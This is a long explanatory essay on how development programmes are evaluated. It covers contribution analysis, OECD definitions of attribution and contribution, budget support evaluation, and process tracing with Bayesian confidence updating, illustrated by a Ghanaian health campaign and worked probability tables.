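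The two fit together because each link in a theory of change is a small package. Rick Davies, whose doubts about the brief are described in the first section, approves of its description of theories of change as "models of causal sufficiency". Workshops alone do not make a research institute try new planning systems, but they may be enough when combined with the right participants and practical help. In a 2019 paper quoted in BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, one test of a good theory is whether the assumptions at each link, together with the previous step, are plausibly sufficient for the next. Another is whether the effort was in proportion to the expected results. An evaluator can apply both tests before collecting data, and a theory that fails them shows where something is missing. If the fish project's theory does not mention feed, for example, somebody should ask where the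 feed will come from.

Mayne also distinguished contributory causes that trigger a change from those that sustain or enable it. Davies doubts that evaluators can reliably tell them apart, and the fish farm example supports that doubt. Whichever of the training and the pond came last looks like the trigger, although the package is the same.

Mayne drew on other accounts of causation besides the idea of packages. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, finds that the method rests mainly on a *generative* account, in which an evaluator shows that something is a cause by showing how it produced its effect. Mayne borrowed the INUS condition and the language of probability from elsewhere. In 2011 Mayne treated a contribution claim as probable, and held that an evaluator could make it when the contribution story met certain criteria. Later, Mayne and Befani worked on expressing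 confidence in such a claim as a number, as some process tracers do.

Mayne's last paper on the subject, published posthumously in 2023, combines these ideas. It distinguishes the claim that one thing leads to another from the events and conditions needed for that to happen. An evaluator cannot observe that workshops cause better planning, but can observe that the planners attended, found the advice practical and had time to act on it, and can reason from those facts to the causal claim.

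### A different question

The new account of causes came with a new question. In his 2008 brief, Mayne contrasts two questions an evaluator might try to answer in step 1. The traditional question is to what extent the programme caused the outcome, and the "managerial" one is whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. By 2012 the aim was to show that an intervention made a difference as a contributory cause, and to explain how and why.

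*Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) matches evaluation questions to ways of thinking about causes. People who look for regular associations ask how large the net effect is, those who look for combinations ask which sets of factors are necessary or sufficient, and those who look for mechanisms ask how the effect came about. On this view, a funder who rejects a contribution analysis because it contains no effect size is judging it by a question it did not address.

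Mayne had several reasons for changing the question. One was that many programmes have no comparison group, so an evaluator who accepts the question "how much?" has to guess or refuse to answer. Another was that the answer may "lack any real meaning" when numerous factors influence a result. By 2011 Mayne was also arguing that in complex settings nobody can isolate an intervention from its surroundings, in practice or in theory.

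That last argument is too strong as a general claim. The 12-point effect in the job training lottery had a clear meaning for those people under those conditions, even though other causes were at work. Mayne's argument is much better for a programme that happens once, in one country, alongside several others that depend on it.

Contribution analysis is also useful where causes work only in combination. A project that supplied books to schools lacking only books could truthfully claim the whole gain, but a charity that copied it in schools without teachers would achieve nothing. For anyone deciding where to send more books, a list of what else has to be in place is more useful than the size of the effect in the first schools. A factorial trial could produce such a list, but with four factors it would need 16 groups of schools. An evaluator who asks how and why the books worked may be able to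 compile most of the list by talking to teachers.

Mayne's claim to do without a counterfactual also needs some qualification. Calling the fish training a necessary part of its package implies that the pond and supplies would not have been enough without it, which is a counterfactual claim. The evaluator supports it with what is known about fish farming and with the experience of families who tried without training, rather than with a control group as in a trial. In White's terms, contribution analysis can do without a comparison group but still relies on a counterfactual for each link in the causal chain, and its conclusions are only as good as the evaluator's grounds for each one.

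The new question leaves out the size of each contribution. Two projects can both be contributory causes of the same rise in fish eating even if one reached ten families and the other ten thousand. Ton and colleagues note that most contribution analyses do not give a figure for the size of a contribution.

### Participants' opinions and the World Bank's guidance

As more evaluators took up the method, they applied it in different ways, and some reviewers criticised these applications. Mayne (2019) replied with several clarifications in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*.

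Mayne argued that credible claims need *causal narratives*, which explain how the intervention worked through each link. Showing that results occurred in the expected order is not enough. Mayne also wrote that external causes play only a limited role in arriving at a claim. The idea of causal packages helps explain this apparent retreat from the fourth condition of 2008. Finding that a fish market opened nearby does not show that the pond training failed, just as finding a lit cigarette does not show that there was no gas leak. An outside factor that worked alongside the intervention is part of a package with it. Evaluators must still rule out rival explanations, so Nielsen and Lemire ask them to distinguish these from contributing factors.

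The clarification with the largest practical effect concerns *stakeholders*, the people who run a programme, pay for it or live with its results. Mayne wrote that their opinions about the programme's contribution are "not central" to a contribution claim. This was a change of emphasis from 2008, when one question in step 4 was whether stakeholders agreed that the programme had made an important contribution. The agricultural project's surveys had also asked people directly how much it had contributed. Mayne now relied on a robust theory of change to guard against bias. The change is consistent with White and Phillips's warning that people overstate their own part in events.

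The fullest recent statement of good practice is the World Bank's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*, which Ton, Delahais and two colleagues wrote and the Bank published in March 2026. It grew out of workshops that the Independent Evaluation Group, which judges the Bank's own work, held with experienced practitioners in 2025. An internal assessment had found that the group's evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently, though they were turning to it for evaluations of whole country programmes, including those in Morocco and Egypt.

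The guidance keeps Mayne's six steps and divides them into theory building and theory testing. Because it is for experienced evaluators and the people who commission them, it describes good work at each step, and a companion textbook gives the instructions. The World Bank evaluators who introduced the guidance single out a few features that they think distinguish good work.

In building the theory of change, the evaluator first sets out how the change happened, and only then how the intervention contributed to it. Evaluators of the agricultural project would begin by asking why research institutes in the region began to plan differently, and then look for the part the workshops played. If they started from the workshops, they could easily notice everything that followed from them but miss the reform law that came in the same year. This order seems to me the most useful part of the guidance,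 because the evaluator considers rival explanations before becoming attached to the programme's own account.

The theory also changes as evidence comes in. The evaluator moves back and forth between evidence, theory and alternative explanations, which philosophers call *abductive* reasoning, instead of treating the initial theory as a hypothesis to accept or reject. The revised theory becomes an "explanation of change". Detectives work in much the same way, and it would be odd to keep a theory of a complicated change after learning that it was partly wrong. The risk is that an evaluator can revise a theory until it fits whatever evidence turned up. Evidence that shaped the theory cannot also test it independently, so a revised link needs fresh evidence, which step 5 is meant to provide.

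The World Bank evaluators also want people with diverse perspectives to take part in every step, particularly in defining the theory of change and refining the contribution claims. Delahais, who co-wrote the guidance, takes a similar view in a textbook chapter, *Contribution analysis*, where evaluators involve stakeholders in gradually forming the claims, then test them systematically.

This is hard to reconcile fully with Mayne's position in 2019, but part of the difference disappears if one separates what people know from what they conclude. A farmer knows whether she attended the training, what she did with her pond afterwards and where she bought her feed, and no evaluator could build a decent theory without her. But her opinion on whether the project was a contributory cause of better nutrition in her district is one piece of evidence among many. Mayne also valued agreement, since one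 of his 2019 criteria for a good theory of change is that people generally agree with it. Nielsen and Lemire take roughly this view. They call the inclusion of stakeholders essential but add that a theory should not rest on stakeholders' perspectives alone.

The difficulty remains when participants help to refine the claims. Project staff who help an evaluator decide how strongly to word a finding know things the evaluator doesn't, but their jobs may depend on the wording. The families in the top row of the fish table are likely to speak well of the training that helped them. The family whose pond failed for lack of feed and the family that buys its fish at the market know just as much about whether the project worked, so an evaluator who wants to consider rival explanations fairly would have to invite them too.

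## What the OECD and aid agencies ask evaluators to show

Aid evaluators seldom choose between White's approach and Mayne's, because the agency that pays for an evaluation also sets its questions. Many agencies take their terminology from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Donor governments meet in its Development Assistance Committee, whose evaluation network publishes their shared definitions and standards. Over twenty years, the OECD has come to include contribution in these texts while keeping attribution.

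### How the glossary changed

The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results Based Management*, first published in 2002, defines attribution as the "ascription of a causal link" between changes and a specific intervention. A note adds that attribution represents "the extent to which" the intervention accounts for the effects, after allowing for factors such as other interventions and outside shocks. An evaluator who followed this strictly would have to show both that the intervention caused the changes and how much of them it caused. The 2002 edition had no entry for contribution.

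The second edition, the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), first appeared in 2023. It keeps the main definition of attribution word for word, along with the phrase "the extent to which". The note now adds that the definition "does not require that changes are produced solely by the intervention being evaluated". White had complained that critics mistake attribution for sole attribution, a reading the new wording rules out.

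Both editions let evaluators attribute effects to "partners" as well as to interventions. The definition has no rule for dividing the partners' joint results, such as the jobs from the £100 million project that CDC and its partner funded.

The French text, which is also official, makes this harder to notice. The English uses "the extent to which", while the French uses *la part des effets observés*, the part or share of the observed effects. A share makes sense for the reading programme, which accounted for 15 of the 80 children who could read. But a French reader evaluating the two investors might look for shares that no comparison can supply.

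In the second edition, the OECD defines contribution as the "role or part played by an intervention, together with other interventions" in bringing about a result. It describes contribution analysis as a way to determine "if – and how –" an intervention contributed. Neither entry mentions the size of the contribution. The edition also adds an entry for *additionality*, which covers money or results that go beyond what would have happened otherwise, including results that come sooner or reach different people. If another development bank had been ready to replace CDC on the same terms, CDC's money would have been a contribution but not additional.

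These additions do not change the policy. The OECD describes the revisions, apart from new definitions of its evaluation criteria, as "minor updates to the original text". The new edition explains the counterfactual as the situation without the intervention, but unhelpfully adds "(the status quo)". In the school fund example, pass rates in the other districts rose by eight points without any fund, so an evaluator who took the status quo to mean no change would have overstated the fund's effect.

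### What the standards require

The OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* reprints the organisation's 2010 quality standards for evaluations, which followed a three-year trial. Under these standards, when an evaluator assesses outcomes and impacts, "attribution and/or contribution to results are explained", so an evaluation can address either or both. Another standard ties the choice of method to the evaluation's purpose, scope and questions. None of the standards is mandatory, and an agency could meet them using only randomised trials or only contribution analyses.

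The standards also ask agencies to consider joint evaluations, which the glossary recommends to help with "attribution problems". If CDC and its partner commissioned a single evaluation, it would report the £100 million once, so nobody could count it twice and get £200 million. Each investor would still lack its own figure to show its parliament or shareholders.

In 2021 the OECD published longer advice on its six evaluation criteria, which are relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Its chapter *Understanding the six criteria* uses "contribution" and "attribution" loosely. To judge effectiveness, evaluators may show either that the intervention caused the changes or that it contributed to them. Where attribution is difficult, the OECD recommends building a contribution story to help find out whether the results "can be attributed" to the intervention.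 Here attribution can only mean a causal link, without an estimate of the effect's size.

The advice on impact is harder to follow. The OECD says the challenge is to identify "the degree to which the intervention causes the impact", and suggests contribution analysis as a helpful method, although it seldom measures that degree. In the same passage, the OECD asks whether the chosen methods will "simply assess the size" of the impact or also explain why and how it occurred, which treats the explanation as an addition to the estimate of size, not a replacement for it.

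The chapter's examples include both kinds of evaluation. Evaluators of land-use planning in the Philippines surveyed 3,000 households in 2012 and again in 2016, and matched places that had German help with similar places that did not. In Liberia, researchers randomised villages to test a programme for adolescent girls, with and without a cash payment for taking part. They could measure what the payment added to the programme, but not the effect of the payment alone. By contrast, evaluators of Swedish peacebuilding in four countries assessed its contribution by collecting accounts of the most significant changes.

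The OECD's companion chapter, *Using the evaluation criteria in practice*, advises evaluators to assess early how far they will be able to attribute effects to the intervention, partly so that funders do not expect too much. Mayne's first step has the same purpose.

### Two attempts to widen the accepted methods

In 2006 the evaluation networks of the OECD, the United Nations and the development banks joined with regional evaluation associations to form NONIE, the Network of Networks on Impact Evaluation. Its members disagreed about methods and began with two drafts. One, mainly by Howard White and Antonie de Kemp, covered experiments and statistical comparisons. The other, by Patricia Rogers and colleagues, covered qualitative methods. NONIE then commissioned a single text to combine them.

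The result was Leeuw and Vaessen's *Impact Evaluations and Development* (2009). They start from the OECD's definition of impact as effects "produced by" an intervention. From this they conclude that evaluators have to attribute impacts to interventions, not just describe what happened, and in most cases have to work out what would have happened otherwise. Up to this point they agree with White, but they also hold that no single method is best for every question. According to the summary by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, statistical methods have the advantage for attribution and where there are many cases, while interventions that are complex or have few cases may need other methods.

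The guidance separates simple interventions from broad ones. To judge whether bed nets reduce malaria, an evaluator can give them to some villages and not others. For a programme that covers several sectors and regions, Leeuw and Vaessen recommend mapping everything that might influence the results, choosing the most important components, and evaluating those in groups. The grouping matters because evaluators who test interdependent components one at a time can credit each with the whole gain, as with the school books.

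The guidance concentrates on effects on households and communities. It gives less attention to how policy dialogue, training for officials and similar work affect institutions, and it leaves out budget support, which is aid paid into a government's general budget. In both areas, comparison groups are scarce and causes usually combine. The guidance represents its authors' views, not an agreed position of NONIE's members.

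Elliot Stern and colleagues, including Mayne, Befani and Rick Davies, made the second attempt in 2012, starting from the evaluator's question. Their study for the UK's Department for International Development, *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations*, included Befani's review of causal models. It concluded that most development interventions are contributory causes, and advised evaluators to choose a design based on the question, the programme's features and the designs available. The table below simplifies how the study matched the three.

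| Question | What an answer needs | Suitable designs |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the effect is due to the intervention? | One main cause, and enough cases for statistics | Experiments and statistical studies |
| Did the intervention make a difference? | Comparable cases in which several causes were at work | Experiments, contribution analysis, systematic comparison of cases |
| How did it make a difference? | A theory of how the intervention worked with other factors | Theory-based evaluation, participatory methods |
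| Will it work elsewhere? | Knowledge of how places differ | Reviews that combine studies, natural experiments, participatory methods |

This settles part of the disagreement between the two camps. A funder deciding whether to extend the Zambian or Liberian equivalent of a job training lottery to a million people needs to answer the question in the top row, and a contribution analysis would be the wrong study to commission. But a funder that helped write one national law cannot answer that question, however much it spends.

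An agency that expects an unflattering estimate of its programme's effect can ask evaluators how the programme made a difference instead of how much difference it made. The methods suited to the "how" question all assume that the programme made some difference. Evaluators can guard against this by establishing whether it did before they ask how.

Official opinion has moved closer to both reports. In November 2023 the OECD's evaluation network discussed a paper on its 40 years of debate about quality. The OECD's *Summary Record of the 30th Meeting of the DAC Network* (2024) describes a shift from treating rigorous impact evaluation as "the sole marker of quality" to accepting a range of designs. Members confirmed that the 2010 standards were still useful. They also heard that evaluations run by agencies' own project teams tend to have weaker methods and less robust conclusions than those run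 by central evaluation offices. Flexible standards rely more on the evaluator's judgement, so they are riskiest in project-level evaluations.

### Following budget support in both directions

Budget support is an extreme case of a shared outcome. The donors' money goes into the treasury, mixes with taxes, and pays for teachers' salaries, road repairs and interest payments. Nobody can trace a donor's dollar to a clinic, and there is no identical country without the aid to use as a comparison. Donors usually combine the money with advice and policy talks, which may matter as much as the money.

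The OECD's evaluation network published a procedure for such cases in 2012, in *Evaluating Budget Support*. It arranges the possible effects in five levels:

1. what donors provide, such as money, advice and policy talks;
2. the immediate effects on the government's finances and its dealings with donors;
3. changes in the government's policies, spending and services;
4. the responses of people and businesses;
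5. longer-term effects, such as growth and lower poverty.

In the first step, evaluators trace the aid's effects as far as the government's own decisions, at the third level. In the second, they start from the outcomes at the fourth and fifth levels and work back to their causes without considering the aid, using statistics where the data allow. In the third, they combine the two analyses and conclude that aid contributed to an outcome if it influenced a government decision that helped produce that outcome.

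Suppose several donors pay $200 million a year into the budget of a poor country that exports copper. Five years later, midwives attend 52 per cent of births, up from 40 per cent, more children are in school, and fewer families in towns are poor. Evaluators might report these findings, which are invented for illustration.

| Improvement | Forward from the aid | Back from the improvement | Did the aid contribute? |
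|---|---|---|---|
| More births with a midwife | Aid helped to pay for new midwives | New midwives explain 8 of the 12 points | Yes |
| More children in school | The government had ended school fees before the aid began | The end of fees explains most of the rise | No |
| Less poverty in towns | Donors persuaded the government to simplify business licences | A rise in the copper price explains the fall | No |

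If evaluators had traced only forward from the donors' work, they would have found that the donors changed the licensing rules, and they might have credited the donors with the fall in poverty. Tracing only backward from the outcomes, they would have learned that midwives and school fees mattered, but not whether the donors had anything to do with either. Working backward also brings in rival explanations early, much as the World Bank's 2026 guidance on contribution analysis does.

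In the example, the procedure yields a figure for the new midwives, who account for eight points, but no firm figure for the aid. The aid's share depends on how many midwives the government would have hired without it. If the government would have hired half of them anyway, the aid accounts for about four points. But nobody ever wrote the budget the government would have adopted without aid, and the best evidence about it comes from old planning documents and from officials who may hope for more aid. The evaluators are on firmer ground saying that the aid contributed. They could also miss effects that bypass government decisions, for example if the inflow of foreign money pushed up the exchange rate and hurt exporters.

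De Kemp and two German researchers, Jörg Faust and Stefan Leiderer, applied this approach in Zambia in *Between High Expectations and Reality*, an evaluation covering 2005 to 2010. They concluded that budget support had helped the government spend more on health and education and so widen access to services, but that rural poverty had remained high. The evaluators could reach this mixed verdict because they judged each link separately. Comparing only poverty rates before and after would have suggested that the aid had achieved very little.

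### Where agencies still want a size

The OECD's efficiency criterion is difficult to apply without an estimate of how large an intervention's effect was. Evaluators have to compare the intervention's results with its cost, and the OECD's 2021 advice suggests using the benefits already attributed to the intervention. One of the OECD's examples is a study of farm subsidies in four African countries. In Zambia the subsidies appeared to raise maize production substantially, but the researchers judged that importing maize for the towns would have been cheaper. They could not have reached that conclusion knowing only that the subsidies contributed to bigger harvests.

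Some agencies went further than the OECD. The US aid agency, USAID, counted an evaluation as an impact evaluation only if it had a rigorous counterfactual, and it required an impact evaluation, where feasible, of any untested approach it planned to expand. Donors that report joint results also have rules for the share of each result they may attribute to themselves.

The most important recent change for evaluators may be a loss of demand. In 2025 the US government closed USAID, which had enforced the American rule, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. Meanwhile, the OECD has been extending its evaluation work beyond aid. Its committees for public governance and for budget officials approved the *Public policy evaluation toolkit* (2025) that January, and the glossary's second edition had already adjusted several definitions to suit governments evaluating domestic policies.

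## The case for tracing the process and stating a degree of confidence

The evaluators of budget support in Zambia had years of national statistics. Someone evaluating an advocacy campaign may have only one ministry's decision, some documents, and the memories of the people involved. Practitioners of process tracing think such evidence can still support a useful finding. They state how confident anyone should be that the campaign contributed, without trying to estimate how much.

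Political scientists, psychologists and historians already use process tracing widely, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED). The guide says the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. A working paper from 3ie describes how Oxfam's British arm brought process tracing into aid evaluation, using it for advocacy and popular mobilisation. For community projects, Oxfam instead compared participants with similar people elsewhere and adjusted for the differences it could observe.

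Barbara Befani then developed a version that expresses the degree of confidence as a number. In a 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish committee that studies aid, Befani recalls that Mayne recognised how much process tracing had in common with contribution analysis. Writing together in 2014, Befani and Mayne described the aim as "increasing our confidence" that an intervention had an impact, rather than measuring the impact. Other proponents include Derek Beach, a political scientist, and Johannes Schmitt, who wrote together in 2015 about using the method in evaluation.

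### A health campaign in Ghana

*Achieving a Shared Goal* (2011), a report by campaigners at the Essential Services Platform of Ghana, called the official coverage figures for the country's National Health Insurance Scheme hugely exaggerated. It estimated that coverage might be as low as 18 per cent, although every Ghanaian paid for the scheme through a sales tax. The authority that ran the scheme replied that the report was inaccurate and its method flawed. Oxfam, which backed the campaign, answered that the main source was the authority's own annual report (Ghana Business News, *Oxfam dismisses NHIA's reaction to report*). It also pointed to an annex that set out each step of the estimate (Oxfam, 2011).

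The campaign wanted free, tax-funded health care for everyone. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported the campaigners' complaint that the scheme's funding was unfair. Getting the government to correct its coverage figures would be an intermediate outcome.

Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated the campaign for Oxfam in January 2013, using process tracing without probabilities (Stedman-Bryce 2013, *Effectiveness Review*). Befani later reworked the evaluation to see how it would look with probabilities, and it became the main example in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce 2017). They call their method *Contribution Tracing*. They objected that theory-based evaluation gave evaluators no guidance on how strongly a piece of evidence supports a contribution claim.

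### Four tests of a claim

Suppose that the insurance authority later revised its coverage figures, and an evaluator claims that the campaign contributed to the revision. The rival explanation is that officials would have corrected the figures anyway, perhaps because their own statisticians had noticed the problem. To judge a piece of evidence, the evaluator asks how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. TASO credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with four tests based on this comparison. The examples here are hypothetical.

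- A *straw in the wind* is slightly more likely if the claim is true. Officials might have met the campaigners several times before the revision, but officials meet many groups.
- A *hoop test* looks for something that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true. If the report influenced the revision, somebody working on the revision must have read it or heard about it. Finding that they had does not prove much, because the press had covered it. Finding that nobody had would nearly sink the claim.
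- A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as an internal memo ordering a recount because of the campaign's 18 per cent figure. Few officials would write such a memo even if the campaign had moved them, so its absence would mean little.
- A *doubly decisive* test works in both directions. If the law obliged the authority to record its true reasons for every change in its statistics, and the evaluator could read the record, the entry would settle the matter either way. Evaluators rarely find anything like this.

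The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group advises evaluators to prepare for these tests by asking what observable traces each action and link in the theory of change might have left.

Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evaluator would probably have found it if it existed. In an example TASO passes on, someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none has learned that there is none. But if the ministry refuses to let an evaluator see its files, the evaluator learns almost nothing from not seeing the memo.

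### Bayes' rule, with numbers

*Bayes' rule* is the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence. Writing C for the claim and E for the evidence, it is

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E given C) × P(C) + P(E given not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the *prior*, the confidence the evaluator had before seeing the evidence. Suppose it is 0.5. The evaluator then finds that the authority's new way of counting members closely follows the campaign's annex. Say the chance of this is 0.8 if the campaign contributed and 0.1 if it did not, since statisticians might have arrived at the same method themselves. The new confidence is

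(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If the campaign contributed in 50 of 100 such cases, the matching method would turn up in 40 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. The claim would therefore be true in 40 of the 45 cases where an evaluator sees the method.

Now suppose that the evaluator had instead run the hoop test. There is a 0.95 chance that the officials knew of the report if it influenced them, and a 0.5 chance that they knew of it anyway. The evaluator finds that none of them did. The chances of that are 0.05 and 0.5, so confidence drops to

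(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.09

Illustrative probabilities for all four tests, again from a prior of 0.5, show how they differ.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
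| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The smoking-gun memo is strong evidence even though the evaluator would probably never find it. The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of finding it if the claim is true and the chance of finding it if the claim is false. That ratio is ten to one for the memo and only about two to one for officials having read the report.

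Some real evidence from Ghana can be weighed in this way. Public Agenda (2013) reported that in early 2013 the country's delegation to a ministerial conference in Geneva conceded that a status report by the campaigners had been useful input to the government's own assessment of health coverage. Governments seldom credit their critics, and the insurance authority had rejected the campaign's earlier estimate outright. But delegates at a conference about universal health care have good reason to be polite about civil society groups. If the chance of such a statement was 0.4 with a real contribution and 0.1 without one, confidence in a contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If politeness raised the second chance to 0.3, confidence rises only to 0.57. The statement concerns only the assessment of coverage, so it is no evidence that the campaign brought free health care any closer.

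Evaluators rarely state their confidence as a decimal alone. Befani's later work attached verbal labels to ranges of confidence, so that a phrase like "highly confident" would mean the same thing throughout a report. An earlier draft protocol, in Oxfam's *Process Tracing* (2013), instead ended with "contribution scores" for each outcome, which a reader could easily mistake for a measure of how much the campaign contributed.

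The tests also fill a gap in contribution analysis, because Mayne's fifth step calls for more evidence but doesn't specify which evidence would be most useful. TASO's *Contribution analysis* summarises how Befani and Mayne would do it. The evaluator runs hoop tests on the intervention and each outside cause to rule out as many as possible, then looks for smoking guns for the causes that remain. The evaluator goes on to a doubly decisive test of the whole theory of change only if there is good evidence on all the relevant causes. This order is practical because a few quick hoop tests can save weeks of searching for a memo. Befani and Mayne tried the combination on a teaching programme meant to improve girls' results at school, and judged it better than either method alone.

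### What 65 French evaluations changed

White counted the influence of an evaluation on policy among the questions with too few cases for statistics. A study in France applied process tracing to that question. Between 2012 and 2017 the French government launched 80 evaluations under its Modernisation of Public Action programme, which was meant to make evaluation the main instrument for reforming national policy. Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère (2019), in *Try again. Fail again. Fail better*, analysed what 65 of them had contributed.

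The programme grew partly out of a French movement of the 1990s that saw evaluation as a way to reinvent democracy, and partly out of a cost-cutting review of policies under President Sarkozy. Officials cared a great deal about whether anyone would use the evaluations. The early ones lacked basic features such as evaluation questions or an account of how the policy was meant to work, but quality improved over time.

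To find out whether the evaluations had been useful, Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère combined contribution analysis with process tracing and applied ten empirical tests to eight of the evaluation processes. They found several pathways by which an evaluation led to reform or failed to, some of them unexpected. Much depended on the context and on the attitude of the people involved. They graded the evidence case by case and did not estimate how much reform the programme had caused.

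Suppose a minister had announced a reform before the evaluators started work. The claim that the evaluation inspired the reform would then fail a hoop test, but the evaluation might still have helped the minister win over reluctant colleagues, which is a separate claim with its own tests. This kind of detail is hard to get from a survey of whether officials "used" an evaluation. However, eight cases cannot show how often French evaluations led to reform. Evaluators have an obvious interest in finding that evaluations matter, so it is a strength of the study that it also traced evaluations that led nowhere.

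### Are the probabilities more than guesses?

The 0.8 and the 0.1 in the Ghana example are the evaluator's judgements, because nobody has records of 100 similar campaigns from which to count them. The table below shows how much the answer changes if the evaluator starts from a different prior or thinks the matching method is more likely to have arisen by chance.

| Prior confidence | Chance of the evidence if the claim is false: 0.1 | Chance of the evidence if the claim is false: 0.3 |
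|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

So one piece of evidence, read by two reasonable people, can leave one at 0.97 and the other at 0.40.

Proponents reply that every evaluator who writes "the campaign probably contributed" makes the same judgements without stating them. Befani and Stedman-Bryce want explicit criteria so that a reader can see which number to dispute. A critic who thinks 0.1 should be 0.3 can change it and see how that affects the conclusion. Evaluators can also write the numbers down before they collect the data, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the claim predicted whatever they found. Itad's *Bayesian Confidence Updating* draws lessons from using the approach in an evaluation for the UK government.

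I find the reply convincing as a defence of writing the numbers down, though it does not make them accurate. The least reliable number is usually the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false, because it has to cover every rival explanation. Suppose the evaluator considers only one rival, the authority's own statisticians, who had a 0.05 chance of arriving at the campaign's method. Confidence in the claim is then 0.94. But a donor might have been pressing the authority to adopt the same method, which would make the match quite likely, say 0.6. If the two rivals are equally probable, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false is their average, 0.325, and confidence is only 0.71. An evaluator who talks mainly to campaigners may never hear about the donor.

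Combining evidence causes another problem. The easy way is to use *odds*, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and multiply them by the ratio for each piece of evidence. A prior of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a 0.8 chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false has a ratio of 8, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If a second official tells the same story and the evaluator gives that a ratio of 8 too, the odds become 64 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

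The second multiplication is valid only if the two accounts are independent. If both officials are repeating a press release, the second would say the same thing whether or not the campaign had mattered, so the ratio for the second account is close to 1 and confidence should stay near 0.89. An evaluator can account for this by estimating how likely the second account is given the first. The estimate might be 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, in which case confidence rises only to 0.90. This correction works only if the evaluator notices the dependence, and people who worked on the same campaign have usually discussed it with each other for years.

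### Confidence is not importance

An evaluator can be almost certain that a campaign contributed even if it contributed very little. If the evaluator found the memo, the record of meetings and the borrowed method, confidence might reach 0.99, though the campaign might only have brought the revision forward by a month. A campaign that contributed much more but left poorer records might get a rating of 0.6. A funder that ranked the two by confidence would be rewarding better records rather than the larger contribution.

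Process tracers accept this. They answer that a funder making a single decision usually can't learn the size of the effect, and is better off with an honest confidence of 0.6 than an invented percentage. That seems right when the question is whether a campaign did anything, but a funder choosing between two campaigns needs more than that. Evaluators can partly address this by testing a more demanding claim. They can apply Bayes' rule to "without the campaign, the old figures would have stood for at least two more years" just as well as to "the campaign contributed". Their confidence in the more demanding claim will be lower but more useful, provided they can find evidence that bears on it, which is the hard part.

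### What a complete chain of evidence can prove

Process tracers, like Mayne, expect to become more confident as they confirm more links between a cause and an outcome. In *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) worked out mathematically how much more confident they should become in a simple case. They studied the *probability of causation*, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

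Their example is a medicine that raises the share of schoolchildren in good health from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy, but even a perfect trial leaves open whether the medicine is the reason, because different explanations fit the same result. Here are two for 300 children.

| | Helped by the medicine | Harmed by it | Healthy either way | Ill either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
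| Story 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Story 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In both stories 200 children are healthy if they all take the medicine, and 100 if none do. In story 1 all 200 of the healthy children owe their health to it, so it certainly helped Ann. In story 2 only half of them do. The trial therefore gives bounds, and the probability that the medicine helped Ann lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. When the treatment raises the chance of the outcome from p₀ to p₁, the lower bound is

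(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ = (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 0.5

Dawid and colleagues then gave process tracing the most favorable conditions they could. They assumed that the medicine works only through a single chain of steps, that researchers know the exact probabilities at every step, and that they observe every step occurring in Ann's case. With a long chain of similar steps, the lower bound still rises only from 0.5 to 0.58.

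A longer causal chain has more links that can fail. For five identical steps to have a combined average effect of about one third, each must have an average effect of about 0.8 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The probability that each step was caused by the one before it is then at least 0.89. But the medicine caused Ann's recovery only if all five links hold, and the probability of that is at least 0.89⁵, or about 0.56.

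Some chains give a higher lower bound. Suppose a prescription is the only way to get a medicine that cures anyone who would otherwise be ill. Everyone who takes the medicine ends up healthy, and two thirds of them would have been ill without it. If Ann took it, the probability that the prescription caused her recovery is therefore exactly two thirds. In general, evidence about the steps in a chain cannot raise the lower bound above 1 − p₀, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without treatment, which is two thirds here.

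Suppose 60 per cent of bills of a certain kind pass without a campaign. An evaluator could confirm that the campaigners met the sponsor, that the sponsor tabled their amendment and that the committee adopted it. Those links alone would still not show that the campaign was more likely than not the reason the bill passed, because the lower bound on that probability could not exceed 0.4.

Missing links are much more informative than confirmed ones. If the prescription could work only through the tablets, and Ann never swallowed them, the prescription did not cure her. So Dawid and colleagues conclude that evidence along the chain can supply hoop tests but not smoking guns. Even the hoop test works only if there is no other route, and campaigns usually have several. A campaign that never reached the committee may have worked through the newspapers.

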